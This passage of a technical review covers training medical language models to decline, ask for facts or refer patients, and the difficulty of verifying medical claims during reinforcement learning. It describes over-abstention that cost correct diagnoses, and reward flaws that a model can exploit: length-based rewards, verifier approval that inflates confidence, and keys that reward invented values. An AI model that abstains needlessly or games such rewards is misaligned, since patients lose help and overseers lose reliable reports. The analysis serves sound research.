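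Evidence on clinicians is more limited, but the ConfiDx study included a test of specific explanations. Experts diagnosed 200 cases, the model received their diagnoses, and the experts then saw its output. With this help, one group of experts did 10.7% better at recognizing uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it. Some of this improvement could come from considering each case a second time. In *The value of doubt*, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the approach makes language models more useful in the clinic, but the experiment used stored hospital notes and didn't measure effects on patients.

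The experts' diagnoses hardly became more accurate, even though disagreement with the model was a useful sign of error. The model's diagnosis differed from 28 of the experts' 38 wrong diagnoses and from only 14 of their 162 right ones, so the expert was wrong in two thirds of the disagreements. The experts may not have trusted the model enough to reconsider, or its alternative diagnoses may also have been wrong.

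## Rewarding a model for declining, asking or referring

When a model detects that it is uncertain which dose of apixaban an 82-year-old should take, it can decline to answer, ask for the missing facts, or refer the patient to a clinician. Training rewards usually score all three the same, as abstention, although they have very different consequences for the patient.

### Three ways not to answer

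A model that declines by saying "I can't tell you which dose is right" is honest, but the patient knows no more than before. Asking "What do you weigh, and what was your last creatinine?" could resolve the question in one more exchange. Saying "Please call your prescriber today" refers the decision to someone who can look up the creatinine.

Asking and referring are both better for this patient than only declining. The model should ask first, because the label gives a definite dose once the model knows the patient's weight, creatinine and other medicines. It should refer the patient if they don't know their creatinine, as many won't, or if their answers suggest that their current prescription is wrong.

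Yang and Wu (2026) make the same distinction in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. They point out that a test that only lets a model decide or abstain can't show whether the model recognizes that more information would help or can choose a useful question.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

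$$p - (1-p)\,\lambda = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda.$$

This is above 0 only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The table shows the resulting threshold for several penalties and the average reward for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average reward at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
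| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 19 | 95% | −3.0 |

The rule works only as well as the model estimates its chance of being correct. A model that estimates a 95% chance when the true chance is 70% will answer even with a penalty of 9.

The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect the harm it would do, so the confidence a model needs before answering should vary with both the question and the answer. A wrong answer about whether to take vitamin D with food does little harm, so a threshold of 50% might be enough. Wrongly telling someone that their chest pain is just a pulled muscle could kill them, so even 90% seems too low for that answer. But the model should tell the same person to call an ambulance even if a heart attack is fairly unlikely.

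Abstaining can also do harm, which a reward of 0 ignores. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, the threshold becomes $(\lambda + a)/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 3$, setting $a$ to −2 lowers the threshold from 75% to 25%, which might suit an emergency in which silence is dangerous. Setting $a$ to 0.5 raises the threshold to 87.5%, which might suit a question that a pharmacist can answer within the hour. Developers could use different values of $a$ for a bare refusal and a quick referral.

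As with confidence figures, hospitals and clinics seem better placed than developers to set the threshold, because they know who uses the model and what happens after it abstains. Few patients could say whether they want a threshold of 75% or 90%. However, hospitals and clinics can set the threshold only if it can be changed after training.

To value asking properly, training has to score the conversation through to its end. Suppose again that 60% of the 82-year-olds who ask this question should take 5 mg, and that the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Stating 5 mg scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and declining scores 0. If the model asks its two questions and the replies raise its chance of being right to 95%, its eventual answer scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 on average. A reward based only on the model's first response gives asking 0, the same as declining.

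### Training with a fixed penalty

TruthRL, a widely used method, trains a model with GRPO and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining, on average, only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, applied TruthRL to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 73% of the trivia questions and got 16% of those wrong. When the researchers instead withheld the original model's least certain answers, leaving the same share of questions answered, 22% of the remaining answers were wrong.

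They also tried rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining, which should move the threshold to 75% and 25% respectively. But the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li found that models did not respond to penalties stated in a prompt, and then proposed Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. They argue that a single model can't serve every penalty because its capacity is limited. A hospital using this method would need one model for vitamin questions and another for chest pain.

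He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler obstacle in GRPO itself. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1 if the penalty is 1, and 1, −9, −9 and −9 if it is 9. After GRPO divides by the spread, the advantages in both cases are +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The size matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare and became rarer during training.

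This probably also explains why changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining had little effect. As long as that reward lies between the rewards for wrong and right answers, its exact value cancels out in the same way.

### Putting the target in the prompt

If one model could follow a certainty target given in its prompt, a hospital could ask for 60% certainty on one service and 95% on another. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried this. It gave the model a random target $t$ with each training question and set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$, but the model learned to ignore the target.

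He and colleagues made two changes. They stopped dividing by the spread, so that a larger penalty has a larger effect. A target of 99% would then bring a penalty of 99, and a few such questions could dominate training, so they also shrink the rewards for high targets. By the end of training, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. The average reward for answering is then

$$p\,(1-t) - (1-p)\,t = p - t,$$

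which is positive exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the target. They phase in the shrinking gradually. Applying it in full from the start left the model unable to tell the targets apart, while leaving it out made the abstention rate swing sharply.

They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested them on eight question sets. For the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When told to answer everything, the model was almost as accurate as one trained with a binary reward (57.4% compared with 58.2%), so it lost little knowledge by learning to abstain.

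This shows that one model can adapt to different targets, but an accuracy of 81% is still well short of the requested 90%. The gap was largest on short questions about obscure facts. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, could answer only about 8% of these correctly, and when it did not decline, its accuracy averaged 37 points below the target. Questions about rare drug interactions may be more like these than like mathematics problems, so a hospital would have to measure the accuracy that a 90% target produces on its own cases.

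### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model could have answered. *CalibraRL* describes this problem in Llama 3 8B, which abstained on some questions that it answered correctly more than half the time when it tried, and on a few that it nearly always got right.

Its remedy uses the other answers in the GRPO group as evidence. From the numbers of right and wrong answers, it calculates the probability $q$ that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%, having started from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. Each abstention in the group then earns

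$$r_{\text{abs}} = 0.5\,(2q - 1).$$

Suppose a group of eight has two abstentions, one right answer and five wrong ones. Then $q$ is 0.94 and each abstention receives about 0.44. With five right answers and one wrong one, $q$ is 0.06 and each abstention receives about $-0.44$. TruthRL would give each abstention 0 in both cases. The adjustment mostly strengthens the signal on either side of a threshold that stays near 50%, so it doesn't by itself produce the caution a chest-pain question requires.

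*CalibraRL* tests two models on three sets of general questions, with documents supplied. It reports fewer wrong answers than strong competing methods and an average 30.8% reduction in expected calibration error (ECE).

None of the training experiments with TruthRL, Reinforced Hesitation, prompted targets or CalibraRL focused on medicine, so it is unknown whether any of these methods would teach a medical model to abstain for the right patients.

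### The case against training models to abstain

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the benefit credited to abstention training has little to do with abstaining. To show this, they compare methods when each answers the same share of questions. Otherwise, a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy could look better than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, even though the second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its surest answers.

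When the methods declined the same share of questions, an average of 84.3% of those TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The average was 84.6% for a method that samples several answers from the original model and declines when their meanings disagree. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, but only because training had also made its answers more accurate.

They therefore train a model for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a separate program. The program reads the model's internal activations, estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and withholds it if the estimate is below a threshold. Averaged over all comparisons, the method's error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL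 was ahead by 0.3 points.

Even if the two approaches perform equally well, the separate program has one advantage, which is that a clinic can change its threshold at any time without retraining the model. But the program needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and these are expensive to produce in medicine. It can also only withhold an answer. For the apixaban question, it could stop the model from stating 5 mg, but it couldn't write the request for a weight and a creatinine value. The argument for a separate program therefore applies to declining and perhaps to referring, but much less to asking.

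### How medical models abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built the MedAbstain benchmark from MedQA and a private set of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini removed the details needed to answer it, and one with both changes. They measured a model's uncertainty by how many answer options it must include in a set for that set to contain the right one at least 90% of the time.

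Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. Removing crucial details raised uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain did. Part of that difference may be mechanical, since the added option can itself count among the answers not ruled out. But the weak response to missing details is worrying, because crucial details are also missing in the apixaban case.

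According to Yang and Wu, *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) also found that models often answer even when they have an explicit option to abstain. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) interpret both benchmarks as evidence that a model's ability to abstain is nearly unrelated to its accuracy. If so, developers can't expect a model to get better at abstaining just because its medical knowledge improves.

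Yang and Wu tested asking and referring separately. For each of 50 synthetic patients, they revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the recorded symptoms and history, which gave 200 situations. Three models chose whether to diagnose, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician, without knowing how much remained hidden. At least two models disagreed in 137 situations.

A patient's chance of getting a question instead of a diagnosis depends on the model. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the record, and in 50% when it had the full record. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when it had three quarters of the record. GPT-5.6 Terra referred patients more often than Gemini did. There is no answer key for which choice was right, and a clinician with the full record might still reasonably want a test.

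The researchers also checked whether Qwen's questions were useful, by comparing the fact it asked for with a random one from the same record.

| After one more fact | Fact the model chose | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave the correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy of the diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

With only 105 pairs, none of these differences is firmly established. They suggest that letting the model choose its own question made it more willing to diagnose but didn't make its diagnoses more reliable. Rewarding the model for each question it asks, without checking whether the reply helped, could make this worse.

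### Training a model to take a history

*Baichuan-M3* describes training that follows a conversation to its end. The model interviews a simulated patient who answers questions but volunteers little. In a quarter of the interviews, the model takes over partway through, after the patient has interrupted with an anxious question about how serious the illness is or how to treat it.

The consultation has four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and a case moves on only if the work so far passes a quality check. This keeps the model from learning to diagnose from a badly taken history.

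For the interview, a verifier first scores the whole conversation against clinical criteria, such as whether the model gathered the necessary evidence. This gives credit for asking about creatinine, but it also encourages the model to ask about everything. When the developers trained with GRPO on this score alone, the model met more criteria but repeated itself more. Subtracting a repetition penalty from the whole interview's score reduced the repeats, but the questions no longer followed logically from one another, probably because the penalty fell on good questions as well as repeated ones.

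Their solution is to reduce the reward only at the faulty step. A second check looks at each exchange for faults such as a repeated question or a safety risk, and assigns a factor $\gamma$. The factor is 1 for a sound step, about 0.9 for stiff phrasing and about 0.1 for a serious fault such as repetition. If a step has several faults, only the lowest factor counts. The advantage of step $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma},$$

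where $R$ is the reward for the whole interview, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the whole-interview rewards in the group, before any reductions.

Suppose four interviews earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so that the mean is 0.6 and the spread about 0.14. In the best interview, the steps have these advantages:

| Step | Factor | Reduced reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the latest creatinine | 1 | 0.80 | +1.41 |
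| Asks about other medicines, stiffly | 0.9 | 0.72 | +0.85 |
| Asks for the creatinine again | 0.1 | 0.08 | −3.68 |

Training strongly discourages the repeated question but still reinforces the rest of the interview. Small faults matter more later in training because the interviews become more alike and the spread of their rewards shrinks, so the same deduction of 0.08 changes the advantage by more.

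One weakness of multiplying the interview's reward by this factor is that a dangerous step scores hardly worse than a safe one when the reward is near zero. The model therefore learns little about danger from the interviews that went worst.

The developers tested Baichuan-M3 on ScanBench, their own set of 303 simulated cases, each with a checklist of about 29 things to find out. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for its questions, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5.2 at its high setting. Experienced hospital physicians scored more than 20 points below Baichuan-M3. On questions that screen for urgent risks, Baichuan-M3 scored 75.8 and the physicians scored 40.1.

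These scores are good evidence that training can make a model ask far more of the relevant questions, but weaker evidence that it interviews better than a physician. A checklist rewards thoroughness, while a physician may skip an item because an earlier reply made it unimportant. The simulated patients also resemble those in training, whereas real patients digress and misremember their medicines. The scores don't show whether the model stops asking questions and refers the patient at the right time.

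### What abstaining costs

The most obvious drawback is that the model may decline questions it would have answered correctly. To measure this, Yang and Wu gave Qwen the same 200 situations but let it only diagnose or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask or refer, 14 of the 32 errors became correct diagnoses or referrals, but it no longer correctly diagnosed 43 of the 105 situations it had got right. New correct diagnoses offset some of those losses, and new errors offset most of the errors avoided. Overall, the share of situations with a correct diagnosis fell by 13.5 points, while the share with a wrong one fell by only 1 point.

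Abstaining can also stop a model from learning. If every answer in a GRPO group is "I don't know", training can't reward a correct answer that the model could have worked out. Zhang et al. cite evidence that abstention training tends to settle into a narrow, cautious range. In their own tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered only 15% of one question set after training with a method designed to prevent this. He et al. give a tenth of their training questions a target of 0, which means the model should answer regardless. This probably helps to keep it attempting answers. Baichuan's developers delay their penalty for false claims for a similar reason.

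A third drawback arises after the model hands the decision to a clinician. Evaluations of abstention usually assume that the clinician will then do as well as they would have without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of them. The AI was a classifier, not a language model, and used X-rays and patient records to score each of the three conditions.

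Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's scores. For the others, the software withheld the scores that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that the message was not evidence of whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions whose scores were likely to mislead.

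| Measure | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the rise in missed treatments. Clinicians who saw the message missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI (42% vs. 31%). Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may have contributed.

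Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, despite the instructions, clinicians may have taken the message to mean the condition was absent, or may have thought more readily of the conditions with visible scores. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

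Unlike this software, a language model can explain a referral. "I can't rule out pneumonia from this X-ray, so please assess it yourself" might keep the condition in the clinician's mind better than a bare message, though the experiment didn't test such wording. Giving an abstention a reward of 0 treats it as harmless. If abstaining makes a clinician more likely to miss a treatment, the reward should be negative, and the threshold for answering should be lower than the simple formula gives.

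## Why medical claims are hard to verify during training

Teaching a model when to abstain, penalizing false claims, and rewarding calibration all require knowing which of the model's answers were right. This can be hard to determine in medicine because the answer key may be wrong, physicians may disagree, and the fact that would settle the question may not appear in any text.

### Errors in answer keys

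Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested current models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and two similar sets. Twelve models all missed 107 of the questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The researchers then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine answer keys without seeing the other models' answers. They counted a key as faulty only if a second reviewer, told to defend it, also rejected it.

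| Questions | Keys examined | Keys faulted | Wrong | Outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models got right (sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer keys for 125 questions, about 4% of the total, were faulted in this audit. No clinicians took part, so physicians might judge some of the keys differently.

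A wrong answer key harms training when some answers in a GRPO group match it, because training then reinforces the mistake. If no answers match, the rewards provide no training signal. The questions that every model missed may therefore do less damage than those on which the models disagreed.

Some faults in medical questions are obvious to a reader. Physicians who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found a dental question whose four options are just the letters A to D, and a MedQA question that refers to a missing summary. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one with the wrong answer for the nerve involved in chewing.

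Answer keys can be much less accurate when a language model helped write them. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a description of the patient. For its reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts and a program did the arithmetic. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each test answer five times without seeing the original (*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, 2025). They generally kept a result if at least four runs agreed. At least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the description. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin.

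Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their answers matched the original ones in 10 cases and the recalculated ones in 37.

The researchers also tested how such errors affect training, and their results are the most direct evidence that faulty answer keys limit what a model can learn from a reward. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same questions, one with the original answers as reference and one with the recalculated answers. On the 50 disputed cases, both copies started at 28% accuracy. The first reached 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The difference was only about 1 point on MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, which is unsurprising because the 50 cases came from those with the largest disagreements.

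For 66 test questions, the recalculated answer was that a score can't be calculated from the description. The original answer key gives a number anyway, so training on that key rewards a model for making up the missing value.

### When physicians disagree

Physicians sometimes give different verdicts on the same answer, and a better answer key doesn't fix that. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so any verdict on a split case agrees with only one of them. Even an ideal verifier could match at most about 89% of the individual verdicts (77.5% plus half of 22.5%).

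Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked information, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was ambiguous and 13.2% of cases without uncertainty. Among HealthBench's themes, context seeking had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%. Verdicts are thus least reliable for asking for missing facts, the behavior the apixaban patient needs most.

Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly help. Some of the remaining variation may be chance. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsy gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

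Disagreement also affects rewards for reasoning steps. When Zheng and colleagues had another physician mark 5,763 steps independently, the physicians agreed on 84.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69.

High raw agreement can mean very little without correcting for chance. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, two reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, yet kappa was close to 0. They approved nearly everything, and two reviewers who each approved 97% of items at random would agree about 94% of the time.

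### Changing guidelines, missing facts and late outcomes

A correct answer key can also become wrong when a guideline changes. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit classed only 3 of 612 keys as outdated, which suggests that this is a small part of the problem on exams. But a model auditor may not know about recent changes, and exam writers may prefer settled topics, while patients also ask about unsettled ones.

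Guidance also differs between countries. European prescribing information for apixaban calls for 2.5 mg when creatinine clearance, a standard estimate of kidney function, is between 15 and 29 mL/min, but the US rule doesn't use that measure. A 75-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL would get 5 mg under the US rule and 2.5 mg under the European one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *FindTheFlaws*. When clinicians disagreed with MedQA answer keys, it was unclear whether the key was wrong, the clinician was wrong, or UK and US practice differed.

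Other facts don't appear in any guideline. If the 82-year-old weighs 55 kg but never mentions it, no search can find that weight. A verifier can mark an invented weight as unsupported, but without the actual weight it can't decide whether 5 mg is the right dose.

The patient's outcome would be the most meaningful test, but a stroke or serious bleed may come months after the advice, and rewards for a training step have to be available within minutes. Medical records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received, so they don't show what would have happened on a different dose that the model recommended.

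A single patient's outcome is also weak evidence of whether a dose was right. Suppose 2% of patients bleed seriously within a year on the right dose and 3% on the wrong one. Telling the doses apart reliably would take about 3,800 patients on each. A reward based on one patient's outcome would usually be the same for both doses.

### The cost of expert checking

Clinicians could judge many of these cases if they had time. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), 18 US primary care physicians checked MedQA questions for errors, missing information and ambiguity. Each question received at least three ratings, so the 1,273-question test set required more than 3,800 ratings.

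The clinicians in Recchia and colleagues' study spent a median of 29 minutes on each hard question. At that rate, reviewing a training step with 64 questions would take 31 hours, even if a clinician could judge all the sampled answers to a question in the same 29 minutes. A run of 300 steps would take about 9,300 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one clinician. Checking every claim would take even longer, which is why Baichuan-M3 uses an automated verifier and stores its verdicts.

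### How well automated verifiers match people

Automated verifiers do best when they only have to compare a claim with a passage. *MedProbeBench* (2026) tested this with references for guideline-style claims, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested it with word-for-word quotations. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) had a judge model and clinicians rate reports about patients with rare diseases.

| Source | What the verifier judged | Compared with | Agreement | Kappa |
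|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedProbeBench* | Whether a reference supports a claim (200 pairs) | Majority of three medical experts | F1 of 86.4% | 0.79 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether a quotation supports a claim (70 pairs) | Each of two annotators | 91% and 89% | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| *MedCaseAgent* | Accuracy of citations (30 assessments) | Clinicians | 80% | 0.73 |
| *MedCaseAgent* | Factuality (30 assessments) | Clinicians | 77% | – |

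The two annotators in *Verifiable by Construction* agreed with each other on 91% of the pairs, slightly more often than the judge agreed with them. Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, the judge was stricter, so using it as a source of rewards would sometimes penalize claims that people accept.

Results are worse on broader questions. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two judge models rated 100 outputs from models that check biomedical claims. Agreement among the four was low, and one judge's verdicts rarely matched either student's. In *AI Consilium* (2026), the best of five judge models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. A developer therefore has to test a verifier separately on each criterion it will score.

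### When most penalties fall on true claims

Even a verifier that judges most claims correctly can penalize more true claims than false ones. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and the verifier penalizes 80% of these and 8% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would penalize 40 of the 50 false ones and 76 of the 950 true ones, so only about a third of the penalized claims would be false.

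The proportion gets worse as the model gets better:

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 64 | 71% |
| 50 | 40 | 76 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 79 | 9% |

A verifier may look precise on a test set with many false claims, but most of the claims it flags in a good model's output may still be true, because a good model makes few false claims.

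The penalty still has some value because a false claim is ten times as likely to receive it as a true one. If the verifier penalizes true claims at random, these errors tend to average out over many answers and mainly slow training. But if it consistently rejects a certain kind of true claim, the model will learn to leave such claims out.

An all-or-nothing reward makes false alarms more harmful. If the verifier has an independent 8% chance of flagging each true claim, a reply with 20 claims, all true, has only a 19% chance of getting the reward.

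### Confidence in the verifier's approval

Verifier errors also distort confidence, because a proper scoring rule calibrates a model to the verifier's approval. Suppose the verifier passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its chance of approval is

$$q = 0.95\,p + 0.30\,(1-p) = 0.30 + 0.65\,p.$$

For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, the sum is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating 43%, more than twice the true probability.

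| Chance of being right | Confidence that earns the most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 95% |

The model overstates its confidence whenever an answer's true chance of being correct is below about 86%, and it does so most for the answers least likely to be correct. A test that uses the same verifier would not detect this, because the model's stated confidence exactly matches how often the verifier approves its answers. A clinic that accepts answers above 40% confidence would accept some that have only a 20% chance of being correct.

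If developers know the two pass rates, they can reverse the calculation: (0.43 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.20. But they need clinicians' verdicts to measure those rates, which may differ between drug doses and diagnoses. The correction also comes too late to change which answers the model learned to give, because training rewards answers the verifier approves, whether or not they are right.

### Agreement as a substitute for expert checking

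A cheaper approach treats the most common answer as correct. To test how reliable such agreement is, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong (100 of 746). On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Using agreement as a GRPO reward can't correct these errors. When all eight answers match, every advantage is 0. When they differ, training reinforces the majority answer, whether or not it is correct. The model's agreement score would rise even if its accuracy didn't.

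The researchers also tried to detect wrong unanimous answers by searching for evidence against each answer and asking again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong cases and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Wrong answers were therefore more likely to change than right ones, but most shared errors remained.

Right votes are much more common than wrong ones, so they can make up most of the changes even when wrong votes change at a higher rate. In a version of the MedQA test with neutral instructions, 12.0% of wrong votes and 3.6% of right votes changed. These were about 12 wrong votes and 23 right ones, so a changed vote was more likely to have been right at first.

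Different models can make the same mistakes, so combining their answers may not improve accuracy. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, a majority vote of twelve models was right on 88.0% of the questions, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. Agreement among models was more useful for finding errors in the answer key. On 94 questions, most models rejected the key's answer in favor of the same alternative. The audit found fault with the key's answer on 59 of these questions. It confirmed the other 35, which suggests that the models shared a mistake there. Such agreement is a good reason to ask a clinician to check an answer in the key, but not to replace it automatically.

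### Self-grading and surface features

A model can also grade its own answers, but a reward based on those grades would often favor a wrong answer over a right one. Wang and colleagues asked the model for the probability that its answer was true. On MedQA, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The share of first-round answers that agreed was a better signal, with an AUC of 0.68.

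A stronger grader reduces this problem. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong models came close to the agreement of individual physicians, but the models showed grading biases and rarely declined to give a verdict. If a grader guesses when it can't determine the answer, training uses that guess as if it were a correct verdict.

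The rewards that are easiest to compute don't measure medical content. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) rewarded Mistral-7B for length up to 50 words, varied vocabulary and punctuation, and penalized answers under five words. The average answer grew from 34 to 63 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences.

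Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in an answer doesn't affect this reward. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a long, varied and medically wrong answer could score well. They noticed no loss of accuracy in five sample questions but didn't measure it, so the experiment shows only that the reward changed the form of the answers.

### Using clinicians' time well

Clinicians can't check everything, so they need to prioritize the most important cases. Ye and colleagues used automated checks to find the largest disagreements and sent only those to physicians. Their training experiment used the automatically recalculated answers, so it is stronger evidence for the screening than for the physicians' corrections. Because all five runs come from the same model, the method also misses errors that they share.

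Clinicians who read a sample of outputs without help may miss many errors. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the reviewer's findings could be false alarms, but in *One note in three*, physician checks confirmed 20 of 21 specific errors found by the paper's own automated review. A physician author did most of the checking, so this isn't independent confirmation. Still, clinicians probably find it easier to confirm a suspected error than to notice one in a long note.

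Developers can also use a random sample to measure the verifier's pass rates. If clinicians identified 200 wrong answers and the verifier had passed 30% of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 24% and 36%. Developers could then correct the model's confidence figures or choose a better verifier. At 29 minutes each, checking 200 answers would take about 97 hours, which is feasible once but not at every training step.

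### Training on criteria that physicians agree on

Developers can also avoid disputed judgments by replacing overall ratings with yes-or-no criteria. RubricsTree, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google, uses more than 100. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed these criteria using about 4,000 questions from users of a health assistant. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant criteria.

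The verdicts agreed with those of a separate panel of six with a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an earlier system that gave broader ratings. Only one of the six was a physician, so the kappa mostly reflects agreement with health experts who are not physicians. The selection step matched the experts' choice of criteria 80.6% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it could leave out a rare but important safety criterion.

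The criteria form a tree, and each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If a safety branch has ten criteria and an equally weighted communication branch has four, each safety criterion counts less than half as much as each communication criterion. A criterion's weight therefore depends on how the developers organized the tree, not on how much harm an error could do.

The researchers used the score as a GRPO reward for three small Qwen models. They trained and tested the models on HealthBench-Consensus, the part of HealthBench with criteria that physicians had agreed on. Scores rose by 66.7%, 55.3% and 40.3% relative to their starting points, with the largest gain for the smallest model. Small models can therefore learn from the reward, but the researchers didn't compare it with another reward or ask physicians whether the final answers were better. That matters because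 rubric scores rose in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues while the answers got worse.

The 22.5% of cases on which physicians split involved the consensus criteria, which Zhang and colleagues call unambiguous. Using only agreed criteria does not remove disputes about whether an answer meets them. Physicians can agree that a reply should ask for missing information and still disagree about whether a particular reply has asked for enough.

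### Searching guidelines and recording disagreement

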